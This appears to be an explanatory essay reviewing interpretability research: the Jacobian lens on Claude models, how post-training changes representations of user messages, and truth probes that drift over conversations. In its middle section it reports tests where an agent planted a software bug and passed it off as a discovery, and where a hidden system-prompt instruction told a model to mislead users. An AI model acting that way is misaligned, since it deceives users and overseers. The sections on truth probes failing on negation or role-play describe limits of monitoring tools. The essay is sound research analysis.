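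Each word has a J-lens vector, which in the toy example is its row in the averaged matrix. A real vocabulary has more words than an activation has dimensions, so unrestricted sums of these vectors could produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. The toy activation (2, 1, 0) is exactly "angry" plus "great", or (2, 0, 0) + (0, 1, 0). This sum doesn't include "sorry", which came second in the ranked list only because its vector overlaps with that of "angry". In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the part of an activation that lies in the J-space accounts for at most about 10% of the variance.

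### Three bands of layers

Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 100, whatever the model's real depth. Up to about layer 38, the readouts are noisy and largely uninterpretable. They almost never match the next token, they concentrate on a few words hardly more than noise does, and the top word persists across neighbouring tokens little more than in shuffled text. All three measures change at around layer 38, where the typical number of J-lens vectors active above chance also rises from almost none to about 25. From about layer 92, the readouts switch to the token the model is about to produce.

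In the middle band, the lens often returns words that appear in neither the input nor the output. When the model read faulty code, the lens returned words about a bug, and when the model read a raw protein sequence, the lens returned the protein's function. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the first intermediate result, 21, reached the top of the lens's list at about layer 71. The second, 42, reached the top about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, did so only in the final layers.

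The model uses at least some of these words. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens lists "spider" before the model gives that answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" component of the activations for "ant", the model answered 6. Similar swaps produced the answer that matched the substituted word for 70% of 50 such questions.

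But words that don't appear in the text can still describe its content. A programmer could find the bug, and a biologist could identify the protein. The middle band holds conclusions, and a competent reader would also reach some of them, so we can't treat everything in it as interpretation rather than content.

Open models show a similar division. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) compared the arrangement of J-lens vectors across the layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that also reads images. Early and late layers differed visibly even when the researchers fitted the lens on a single prompt, and the pattern with 100 prompts closely resembled the one with 1,000, so the division is unlikely to depend on which prompts were averaged. *JLence* rebuilt the method from its description on a laptop, for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models, and its Jacobians agreed with direct numerical estimates to within about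 1% to 2%.

### What the early silence means

If the lens finds no words in the first third of the network, the model may not have formed any concepts there that it could put into words, or the lens may fail at that depth. Gurnee and colleagues raise both possibilities. The second has become more likely since Blank and colleagues proposed the R-lens, a variant that limits the build-up of errors as the calculation runs back through the layers. *U-Space* (2026) reports that the R-lens reads earlier layers more cleanly, so the failure to find words there seems to be at least partly due to the original lens.

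Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for a change at layer 38 without the lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two country names:

input = (1 − α) *e*(B) + α *e*(A)

where *e*(A) and *e*(B) are the first-layer vectors for the two names. At each layer, they measured how far the resulting activation lay along the line from pure B to pure A:

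*s* = (*h*(α) − *h*(B)) · (*h*(A) − *h*(B)) / ‖*h*(A) − *h*(B)‖²

The value of *s* is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. Across 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, *s* rose smoothly with α in the early layers. From around layer 38, it stayed close to 0 until α reached a threshold, then jumped close to 1. Even when the blend was most ambiguous, the activations in later layers usually represented one country more strongly than the other, and which one depended on the sentence.

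A theory from neuroscience prompted this test. It holds that information becomes available for report and reasoning when it enters a shared "global workspace" in the brain, and that entry is all or nothing. Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond to the J-lens work in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the theory, objected in their first draft that nobody had shown all-or-nothing entry into the J-space, and suggested testing for this with inputs of graded strength. The Anthropic researchers then added the blending experiment, which Dehaene and Naccache accept shows a quick move from ambiguity to one option.

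This is evidence that layer 38 matters in the model's computation and not just to the lens. But no text would produce the blended vector. The experiment resembles deciding whether a smudged word says "France" or "Spain", when the reader is still working out what the text is. Hanna and Mueller's garden-path fragments, where the features for both parses stayed active, are more like wondering which kind of "bank" a friend meant, when the word has already been read. The lens also listed the country names well before layer 38 when the input was a single, unblended name, so the early band isn't completely empty.

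The middle band may contain further stages. In one experiment that Dehaene and Naccache describe, Claude read a passage about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and had to name either the country it implied or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from late layers in the band made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Removing it from early layers in the band hardly affected naming the implied country, but the model failed to avoid "France" about five times as often when told to name a different one. So the same word in a readout can reflect what a passage implies at one depth and what the model is preparing to say at another.

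### Processing that survives without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues tested what the J-space is for by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token, across a range of layers, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did fourteen tasks. Even removing them across the widest range of layers barely changed scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions, extracting answers from a passage, and judging sentiment and grammatical acceptability. Accuracy on questions that require a silent intermediate step, like the one about the spider, fell from near-perfect to almost zero. The model's translations, summaries, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, with its J-space intact. Performance on math problems dropped much less when the model could write out its steps.

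On ordinary text, the model stayed fluent but lost track of facts it had to infer from context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. Scores on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, also fell sharply, so Anthropic is only partly right to list recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space. The model's ability to choose the correct fact from a list declined less than its ability to produce one.

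More specific interventions show that a word can appear in the readout without affecting how the model performs the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" vector with the "French" one. The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence had been inserted. Across eight passages, the name of the language appeared in the readouts about equally often in all of these tasks.

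Information can also guide the output without appearing in the lens readout. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. But the lens showed no numbers, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared at twenty positions in one passage, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

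### Is the surviving processing neutral?

The surviving tasks count against a revised version of the original proposal that these results might suggest, in which processing outside the J-space registers the content and interpretation happens inside it. To judge the sentiment of a review, a model has to decide whether it is praise or a complaint, and it can get this wrong. Choosing a parse for "After the politician signed the bill" also goes beyond what the words establish. If the model can still parse text after losing the contents of its J-space, it is probably still making such choices, in a form that the lens doesn't put into words.

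The ablation is also weaker evidence about classification than it seems. Gurnee and colleagues left in any word among the model's ten most likely outputs, to avoid blocking the answer itself. When the task is to label a review as positive or negative, those two words are probably among the ten, so the ablation could have removed most of the J-space but left the part the task required. This exception is unlikely to protect "spider" in the question about spiders, because the model needs that word to reach "8" but has no reason to output it.

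Testing whether a model reads a text before interpreting it requires varying its purpose in reading, and one of the experiments does this. The model read the same short passage after being asked either for the next word or for the next word's part of speech. When asked for the next word, it correctly supplied an adjective, but words for "adjective" appeared nowhere in its internal representations of the passage. When asked for the part of speech, such words appeared at three positions. The same happened with the past tense.

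The readout changes with the model's purpose in reading, even when the tokens are identical, so it isn't neutral. It isn't interpretive framing either, because the passage called for an adjective in both cases and the model acted on that both times. The question changed which part of the content the model put into a form it could report. A word missing from the lens readout is therefore poor evidence that the model missed the point. A model translating a hostile message may represent the hostility well enough to choose the right words without "hostile" ever appearing in the readout.

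A researcher could test directly whether the surviving processing is neutral by casting the model as a customer-service agent in some runs and as a linguist in others, then asking each whether the passenger is hostile, both with the J-space intact and with it removed. The answer words would have to be arbitrary, such as "A" and "B", because the removal spares the model's likely outputs and could otherwise spare "hostile" too. If the answers differed between the roles only while the J-space was intact, the framing would depend on the J-space. If they still differed without it, some framing would happen elsewhere.

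### What a list of words leaves out

In the second invited commentary, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long distinguish the J-space from whatever workspace a model may really have, which they call the W-space. The J-space contains one direction per token, so "dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" may have three directions for one concept, while "sheepdog" may have none of its own because it takes more than one token. The W-space might also have separate representations for a dog that does something and a dog that something happens to, a difference that no single word marks.

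A test on open models suggests that this last gap is real. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) first confirmed on three models that the lens worked as expected, then trained probes to recover role-filler binding (which thing plays which role). The probes did no better on the J-space than on a matched random subspace. At one layer of Gemma 3 12B, the accuracies were 0.323 and 0.322. After retuning, the probes reached at most 0.645 on the J-space and between 0.678 and 0.724 on the random subspace. A readout of "angry", "passenger" and "staff" may therefore not show who is angry with whom, even if the model has computed it.

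The readout can also include things that the model isn't specifically considering. After Claude read a list that so far contained only "shark", its readout included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". Gurnee and colleagues think that such groups of words represent a broader theme. An auditor who finds "threat", "police" and "weapon" in a readout may be seeing three separate judgements or one topic.

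Most of what a model represents about a concept lies outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activations just before Claude answered "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average over other concepts. Only 6% to 7% of the resulting vector's variance was in the J-space. They then split the vector into the parts inside and outside the J-space, scaled both to the same strength, and used each to replace the item that the model had chosen when asked to think of, say, a sport. The part inside the J-space put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, and the part outside did so in 5%. The model thus carries information about a concept in two forms, and only the form in the J-space has much effect on what it reports.

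The lens picks out directions by their effect on the output, so to some extent we should expect those directions to affect the output more than others do. Butlin and colleagues make a similar point about the finding that J-lens vectors influence unusually many parts of the network. They think there is strong evidence that some representations are specially available for report and reasoning, but not yet conclusive evidence that these form a single workspace.

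The averaging also adds a bias. The lens favours directions whose effects grow through the layers and stay consistent across contexts, according to research cited in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. If a model's representation of an interpretation has an effect only in one unusual kind of conversation, averaging over 1,000 ordinary prompts may remove it. In the toy example, "angry" survived because it had an effect in both contexts, but a direction that meant "this passenger is testing me" in airline chats and had no effect elsewhere would barely show up in the average.

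## Does training a model as an assistant change how it represents the user's words?

A base model and its post-trained version share a design and most of what they learned from text, so any difference in their activations on the same message must come from the later training. There is reason to expect a difference even before the reply begins, because a base model has to predict every next word, including the user's, while a post-trained model only has to write the assistant's side. The post-trained model's activations on the user's words can therefore hold other information. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* cites earlier evidence that post-trained models store intended replies in these activations, more than base models do.

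### One message, two models

Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to a production model and its base version. In their clearest example, a user reports taking Tylenol and adds that "all my pain is gone". The dose is either 1,000 mg or a dangerous 8,000 mg, as in the test with the "terrified" vector. They read the lens at the word "is", before the user has asked for anything.

| Dose | Post-trained model | Base model |
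|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mg | "safely", "safe", "maximum" | "pain", "now", "feels" |
| 8,000 mg | "unsafe", "dangerous", "WARNING" | "pain", "now", "feels" |

The clause about the pain is the same in both versions, so the post-trained model must have carried information about the dose forward to that clause. The base model's readout reflects only the sentence around the word.

To see whether the pattern was general, the researchers wrote three small sets of prompts. For each prompt, they chose in advance which words would indicate the assistant's reaction.

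| Set | Prompts | Typical message | Words that count as the reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bereavement | 9 | How can I best preserve a late relative's letters? | sorry, loss, grief, sympathy |
| Hazard | 10 | An account of sanding old paint without a respirator | danger, unsafe, warning, toxic |
| Withheld answer | 7 | Think of an item from some category, but don't reveal it yet | whatever item the model goes on to name |

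At every token, they took the median rank of these words over the middle layers, then compared the best rank anywhere in the user's message with the best rank in the reply. During the reply, the words ranked at the top of both models' readouts, which is unsurprising, since both wrote similar replies (each told a bereaved user "I'm sorry for your loss"). During the user's message, the words ranked at or near the top in the post-trained model, but usually not in the base model.

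### Comprehension or a reply in preparation?

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that post-training gives the J-space the assistant's point of view. Their results don't establish that only the post-trained model interprets the user's message while reading it.

"Unsafe" and "dangerous" may show comprehension of the content, since 8,000 mg of Tylenol is dangerous however the model interprets the message. The base model's readout is further from a neutral reading of the message, because it stays the same when the content changes. But the content doesn't determine which fact the model represents. The message also supports the conclusion that the user feels better, and the post-trained model's readout favours the conclusion that matters to someone about to give advice. "WARNING" differs from "unsafe" and "dangerous" because it is something one says to a person rather than a property of a dose.

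The bereavement words have the same ambiguity. "Loss" and "grief" describe what has happened to the user, while "sorry" and "sympathy" belong to a listener's response. The score uses only the best-ranked word, so a high score could come from understanding that someone has died, or from an assistant's habit of apologising, which might put "sorry" near the top on any message. Testing the same words on questions about a living relative's letters would help separate these explanations, but the researchers don't report such a control. The comparison between two doses of Tylenol does provide a control, but only for that example.

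The withheld answers are the best evidence that the activations on a user's words can hold part of the reply. If the user asks for an animal and the model later outputs "elephant", nothing in the request determined that choice, so "elephant" in the readout can't be comprehension of the text. If the model can prepare this reply while reading, it could also be preparing its condolences and warnings. The lens is especially likely to pick up such preparation because it selects for words the model might output. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to define which representations are intermediate and which are of the coming output, and that predicted words sometimes appear in the middle layers too.

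In the Tylenol example, the preparation can't be very specific. The attention mask hides the user's request at "is", so the model could have at most a general disposition to warn. Assigning the model a role before the message would help test for this. Suppose the system prompt says that the model's only job is to translate the user's messages into French, which gives it no reason to warn anyone. If "unsafe" still appeared at "is", it would probably not be preparation for a reply. If it disappeared, we would learn less, because the new task could have changed what the model represents about the text as well as what it was going to say.

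The misreading test could separate the fact from the model's own judgement by using a dose of medicine that is harmless but that the model calls dangerous when asked in a separate run.

The researchers also don't report removing "unsafe" from the model's representation of the user's words to see whether the warning in the reply goes away. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes an experiment closer to this in an invited commentary on the J-lens paper. He and two junior colleagues fitted the lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary includes Chinese phrases as single tokens. Phrases meaning "what does this mean" tended to appear in the lens's output at the end of ambiguous text, such as the message "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." The model normally recognised the pun, but when Nanda's team steered against these phrases, it replied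 by praising eggs as a nutritious breakfast.

This is some evidence that the phrases play a part in how the model interprets the message. But the prompts were few and hand-picked, ablating the phrases had little effect, and Nanda warns that steering can break a model. The steering also covered the formatting tokens after the message, and steering at any single position had no effect, so the experiment doesn't show that the model had interpreted the message by the user's last word. Nanda's team tried to replicate several of the original J-lens experiments, with mixed success, but the comparison of base and post-trained models wasn't among them. He expects the lens to produce many false positives.

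### What the base model is a baseline for

Both models received the same text, so the base model is a good control for the text itself. If the wording and ordinary pretraining were enough to produce "unsafe", the word should have appeared in both readouts. It appeared in only one, which shows that post-training changed what the lens returns.

It doesn't show where that difference lies. Post-training alters the later layers as well as the activations, and the lens stands in for the later layers. A word can rise in the readout because the activation has changed, or because the model has become more likely to produce that word from the same activation. Reading both models' activations with each model's lens would help distinguish these causes, just as swapping verbalizers between two targets would. If the base model's activations yielded "unsafe" through the post-trained model's lens, the assessment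 was already present in those activations and training had made it easier to put into words.

The base model's readout also doesn't show that the model failed to represent the danger. The base model wrote similar replies, so it could compute the appropriate reaction once the assistant's turn began. It may have done so only then, using the dose stated earlier, or it may have already represented the danger in a form that the lens doesn't detect, as happened with line lengths. A simple probe for dangerous doses, trained on the base model's activations at "is" and checked against the first-layer embeddings, would better test whether the information is easy to extract.

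A base model also processes the user's message for a purpose, which is to predict how the message continues. Words like "pain", "now" and "feels" would help with that. To predict the continuation, the model has to infer what sort of person is writing, which involves classification as much as an assistant's work does. Butlin and colleagues describe the base model as representing properties of the user on the user's turn, while the post-trained model sometimes represents the assistant's possible reactions. Comparing the two models shows how their different purposes affect the readout, but not how a model with no purpose would represent the message.

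### Training only the reply

The base and post-trained models differ by all of post-training, so comparing them doesn't show which part of that training made the assistant's reactions appear in the model's representations of the user's message. A smaller experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests that learning what to say is enough to change what a model represents while reading.

Researchers took records of Claude Haiku 4.5 working on ten thousand tasks and cut each off at a random turn. To each record they added a question, such as what the most honest course would be, and a reflective answer. Haiku had written these answers with help from a list of ethical principles, and the researchers then deleted the list. They trained the model on the answers alone, then tested it in situations where nobody asked it to reflect.

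In one test, the model read the record of an agent that had planted a software bug and passed it off as a discovery. Then the model had to summarise the agent's progress. In the other, a system prompt gave the model a professional role with a hidden instruction to mislead, and a user asked an innocent question. Another model graded the answers from 0 (full disclosure) to 1 (deception).

| Test | Original model | Original, with ethics words ablated | Trained model | Trained, with ethics words ablated |
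|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bug (27 records) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instruction (100 scenarios) | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" ranked higher in the readouts on the prompts, before the model had written anything. Ablating the vectors for such words undid most of the improvement in the first test and part of it in the second. In the second test, the ablation also made the original model worse, by 0.10, so not all of the trained model's 0.18 rise comes from what training added.

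The experiment is better causal evidence than the comparison with the base model, because it makes a single change and then reverses it. It supports the view that training a model in what to say also changes how it represents the input. But the ablation doesn't distinguish words that were active during reading from words that might become active during the reply. If a model represents "honest" when it reads a deceptive instruction, it may have classified the instruction or be preparing to refuse.

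### Signs of self-monitoring

Some readouts in the post-trained model seem to be about the assistant's own behavior. These are indirectly relevant to how the model represents the user's words, because if the J-space contains a lasting view of how the assistant should behave, the model might also interpret the user's messages from that view.

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play 40 characters, including a demon and a poet. They also gave it 12 long conversations in which the assistant gradually drifts from its usual character. At the "Assistant" token that opens the model's turn, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high in both cases. They did not when the system prompt simply identified the assistant as Claude, and they never ranked high in the base model. The researchers take this to mean that the model represents its upcoming response as different from what it would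 normally say.

The word "disclaimer" appears in none of the transcripts, so the readout isn't just repeating the text. But an instruction to play a demon makes it clear that the result will be fictional, so in the role-play setting that word could describe content. The drifting conversations are stronger evidence because the change is gradual. Even there, another model had written the assistant's earlier turns, and Sonnet may have been responding to an unfamiliar style. The readout was also taken just before the reply, so it's hard to rule out that Sonnet was preparing to write an actual disclaimer.

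The next experiment handles that problem better. The researchers first asked Sonnet to choose between pairs of outcomes with no accepted right answer, such as better animal welfare and lower food prices. Where it had a clear preference, they started its answer for it with the option it had rejected. Right after "Option A" or "Option B", the token "BUT", in capitals, became prominent in the readout. They compared this with three other forced beginnings:

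- the option that the model preferred
- an obviously wrong choice on behalf of someone else, such as a cost-of-living campaigner who opts for dearer food
- a factual error, such as the wrong capital city

"BUT" was much weaker in all three. Words such as "false" and "although" were less specific, because in both models they also appeared after the factual errors and the wrong third-person choices.

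The model rarely acted on this apparent objection. In 88% of cases it went on to argue for the option it had rejected, and in 11% it ended its turn. In the one remaining case, it backtracked only to say that it had no preferences. After the factual errors and wrong third-person choices, it argued for the forced answer 3% of the time. So "BUT" was strongest where the model was least likely to correct itself, which counts against the idea that "BUT" shows the model preparing a correction. Ordinary hedging is also an unlikely explanation, since an argument for the preferred option would contain some hedging too.

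The base model is a weaker control here than it seems, because it may not have shared the post-trained model's preferences. If it didn't prefer animal welfare to cheap food, the forced answer didn't conflict with its preferences, and the absence of "BUT" is little evidence about whether a base model could register such a conflict.

In the last experiment, the models had to copy a sentence without thinking about a named concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Both copied it perfectly, and the forbidden concept appeared in both readouts anyway. The post-trained model's readout also contained "damn". Across 40 concepts, the results under this instruction were as follows:

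| Word in the top five at some point | Post-trained model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| A word beginning with "fail" | 93% of trials | 17% |
| "damn" | 82% | 30% |

When the instruction was to think about the concept, neither kind of word ever appeared. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively call this a trace of metacognition and consider it more speculative than the other two results. They haven't shown that the words result from failing to suppress the concept rather than from the instruction itself. Suppression failed in nearly every trial, so there were hardly any successes for comparison. Dehaene and Naccache nevertheless describe "damn" as appearing after the model fails to comply, and suggest that the base model's workspace lacks self-monitoring. The first claim goes beyond the evidence, and the base model's figures of 17% and 30% are hard to reconcile with the second.

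### One character among several

Gurnee and colleagues cite two other studies that suggest models don't represent the assistant in a special way. Lu and colleagues found that models represent the assistant's persona with mechanisms similar to those they use for human and fictional archetypes. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same directions encode an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a third person or the assistant.

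The two findings are compatible. A model can use the same direction for an emotion regardless of who feels it, while training it as an assistant can change whose reaction that direction represents at a given word. But sharing directions makes it harder to tell whose emotion a readout reflects. When the "terrified" vector rises on the cheerful words of someone who has taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, we can't tell from the vector alone whether the fear is the user's, the assistant's or a typical onlooker's.

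It is also unclear whether post-training favours this particular assistant's point of view or just that of whoever speaks next. In Butlin and colleagues' summary, the paper's tentative view is that a base model adopts different points of view at different times, and post-training draws it towards a single persistent one. A researcher could test this by using the system prompt to cast the model as a reckless friend before the Tylenol message. If the readout at "is" became approving, the representations of the user's words would reflect the reaction of whoever speaks next. If it stayed at "unsafe", they would still reflect the usual assistant's reaction despite the role. The "fictional" and "disclaimer" readouts support the second outcome, but they come from the start of the reply, not the user's words.

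### What a model infers about its user

A model can also infer attributes of the author. Chen and colleagues trained probes for such attributes of users in 2024. These are some of the clearest cases of interpretation, because the text rarely establishes the attributes. Someone who writes "I like dinosaurs and eating candy" may be a child, but could be an adult.

A small later project, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, tested this on Llama 3.2 3B. It used 600 conversations, written by GPT-3.5, in which the user was a child, an adolescent, an adult or an older adult. It added "I think the age of this user is" to the end of each conversation and trained linear probes on the last token's activations. Some probes reached 95% accuracy. They classified a message about dinosaurs and candy as a child's and a request for things to do in retirement as an older adult's.

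Those added words make the result hard to interpret because they practically prompt the model for an age, so the probe may have detected the answer the model was about to give. If the model infers an age only when something calls for one, a probe on the user's own words would find much less. The author also found that the probe's predictions depended largely on age-related nouns. A classifier that saw only those nouns might do nearly as well, but the project doesn't report that baseline.

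A second experiment changed the user partway through. In 48 conversations the user announced the change, and in 48 others a new person began writing without notice. The probe switched to the new age group almost immediately after an announcement, and took an average of zero to two turns without one, depending on the new user's age. In one announced change, a mother takes over from her child and asks for dinosaur activities for a six-year-old. This kind of test is useful because a probe that only counted childish topics should be slow to switch. But the word "mother" is a strong cue, and the author leaves a systematic test with conflicting nouns to future work.

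The model itself did poorly when asked for the user's age group. It overwhelmingly answered "child", and it was no better at giving a code word for the right group. Steering towards the correct group improved both results, which the project presents as a way to unlock latent knowledge. But adding an "adult" direction would probably make the model more likely to answer "adult" about anyone. If steering towards a wrong group made the model give that wrong answer just as readily, it would show that the steering was supplying the answer.

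If the probe is accurate and the model's answers are inaccurate, then the conversation contained good evidence of the user's age, and that evidence was easy to extract from the model's activations, but the model didn't use it when asked. The model may still have used it elsewhere, such as in choosing which books to recommend. Until we have evidence that it did, we can treat the probe's output as a sound inference about the user, but we can't attribute that inference to the model.

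## Do truth probes follow the facts or the role that a conversation sets?

The sentence "Denver is in Vietnam" contains no sign that it is false. A model can judge the claim only by comparing it with what it learned in training, so a readout of "true" or "false" describes the model's assessment, not the content of the text. Such a readout could show an auditor that a model is asserting something it represents as false. But a model may also represent what a character in the text believes, or which answer a conversation makes likely. When an honest assistant answers a plain question, the model's assessment, the character's belief and the likely answer usually all match the facts, so a probe trained on plain questions could be tracking any of the three.

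### Truth directions

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to read a model's knowledge from its activations without telling the probe which answers were right. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes/no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the activation for the first text and the average "No" activation from that for the second, so that the probe can't simply detect the answer word. A linear probe then gives each text a probability *p* of being true. Training minimises the average over all questions of

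*L* = [*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + min{*p*(yes), *p*(no)}²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. But 0.1 and 0.9 also give 0.01, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues evaluated the probe using whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

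Averaged over five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was early evidence that a probe could follow the facts even when the context made the model's answers less accurate.

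Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used labels and very simple statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They recorded the activations of LLaMA-2 models at the punctuation that ends each statement. Their simplest probe uses the difference between two averages:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were over 95% accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary. These probes weren't just detecting probable text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though "France" makes the statement false. Probes trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance on some sets of statements like this.

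Marks and Tegmark then added the direction θ to the activations for false statements and measured how far the model's output moved towards "true". A score of 1 means the output favoured "true" as strongly for false statements as it normally did for true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction fitted to statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85. A direction found by logistic regression on the same data scored only 0.33, although the two probes were about equally accurate. A direction fitted to probable and improbable text scored 0.70 despite being a poor truth probe, so a direction that changes the model's output doesn't necessarily represent truth.

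They limit "truth" to whether a simple factual statement is true or false. If someone asks for a wrong answer and the model replies that Paris is in Egypt, they call this compliance and leave it out. They also acknowledge that they can't use uncontroversial statements to distinguish what is true from what people commonly believe.

### What else a truth probe can find

Truth probes can fail on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on a LLaMA model with affirmative statements and tested them on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". At layer 52 of 60, the probes were 81.0% accurate on scientific facts but 37.3% accurate on negated ones. Accuracy so far below 50% suggests that the "not" often didn't change the probes' output. Even after the researchers added the affirmative versions of the test sentences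 and some negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts was only 60.1%.

Marks and Tegmark found a similar problem at layer 12 of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. The direction that best separated true from false statements about cities was almost at right angles to the one for their negations. The two directions lined up only in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model represents both truth and something like close association, such as that between "Beijing" and "China". Truth and association coincide in affirmative statements but not in negated ones. Training on both statements and their negations made the probes generalise better.

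Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, identified a more basic problem with CCS. For any yes/no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, a probe has zero loss if it gives the "Yes" text a 1 and the "No" text a 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. So the loss doesn't favour truth over any other such property. This proves that such probes exist, but not that training a linear probe on a real model would produce one.

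Their experiments showed that it could. They gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The CCS probes' accuracy at judging whether a review was positive fell to 50%, while many of them detected the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt said that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

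The prompt also said that everyone copies Alice's answers, which made her opinion the likely next answer. The probes may have detected that likely answer rather than a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues offer an even simpler explanation, that the probes detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer.

A third experiment removed that cue by having Alice give no opinion on the final text. In the examples at the start of the prompt, she identified the topic of each text correctly unless it was a company, in which case she answered wrongly because she disliked capitalism. For texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer that Alice would give, and the rest predicted the right one. The probes differed only in the random numbers from which training started. Two other unsupervised methods mostly predicted the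 right topic.

The probes trained with labels still worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations still contained the correct answers. CCS had found the most prominent difference between the two texts in each pair. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, which is the answer word, but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most prominent difference is not necessarily knowledge.

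### Measuring drift over a conversation

A probe trained on labelled examples avoids this problem in the contexts those examples come from. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether such a probe still works later in a conversation. They mainly studied the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, using yes/no questions for which "yes" and "no" were correct equally often. Some questions were about basic facts, and others were about the topic of a particular conversation.

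The researchers presented each question twice, once with "Yes" as the assistant's answer and once with "No", and recorded the activation on the answer word, so they could score answers that the model would never have given. They trained a logistic regression probe on 90% of the general questions. As before, the margin is the total by which factual answers outscore non-factual ones.

The following example uses invented scores. "No" counts as the factual answer to all three questions, and a score above 0 means the probe classifies an answer as factual.

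| Question | "No", before | "Yes", before | Difference | "No", after | "Yes", after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you experience qualia? | 2 | −1 | 3 | −3 | 1 | −4 |
| Can you feel pain? | 1 | −2 | 3 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Do you get bored? | 2 | −2 | 4 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Margin | | | 10 | | | −4 |

The margin can be negative even when some questions haven't flipped. On the third question, the probe still ranks "No" higher after the conversation. On the second, it ranks "Yes" higher but classes both answers as non-factual. Similarly, in the real data, one conversation lowered the scores of all answers somewhat and also reversed their order.

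### Opposite day and the refitted probe

When the user announced "opposite day", the probe's gap between factual and non-factual answers shrank. It then reversed over the next two turns, in which the assistant gave wrong answers. A probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way. Both results also appeared, with more noise, in Qwen3 14B, a model from a different developer.

Lampinen and colleagues trained a new probe because the earlier one might only have tracked the behaviour that the model treated as correct. The new training data included each general question both in an empty context and after the opposite-day exchange, and the labels always matched the facts.

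This refit rules out the explanation that the activations represent only whether an answer is the expected one and whether it is opposite day. If they did, a linear probe would have to score expected answers higher in an empty context, where they are factual, and lower on opposite day, where they are not. It can't do both, because it has a single weight for "expected". If the refitted probe ranks the factual answers higher in both contexts, it must be using something else. That could be the truth of the answer or a feature specific to games in which people say the opposite of what they mean.

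### Consciousness and chakras

The researchers then took two conversations that Gemma hadn't written and presented them as its own. In one, from earlier published research, a user and a model discuss whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras, which some traditions regard as energy centres in the body, and eventually calls itself a god.

In both cases, the refitted probe's margin stayed roughly the same on general questions but became negative on questions about the conversation's topic, meaning that the probe scored the non-factual answers to those questions as more factual. The original probe, trained without opposite day, gave similar results. The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the network, as soon as a probe could reliably detect factuality, and persisted through the later layers. So the probe could not detect the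 facts about the topic at any layer before the conversation affected its scores.

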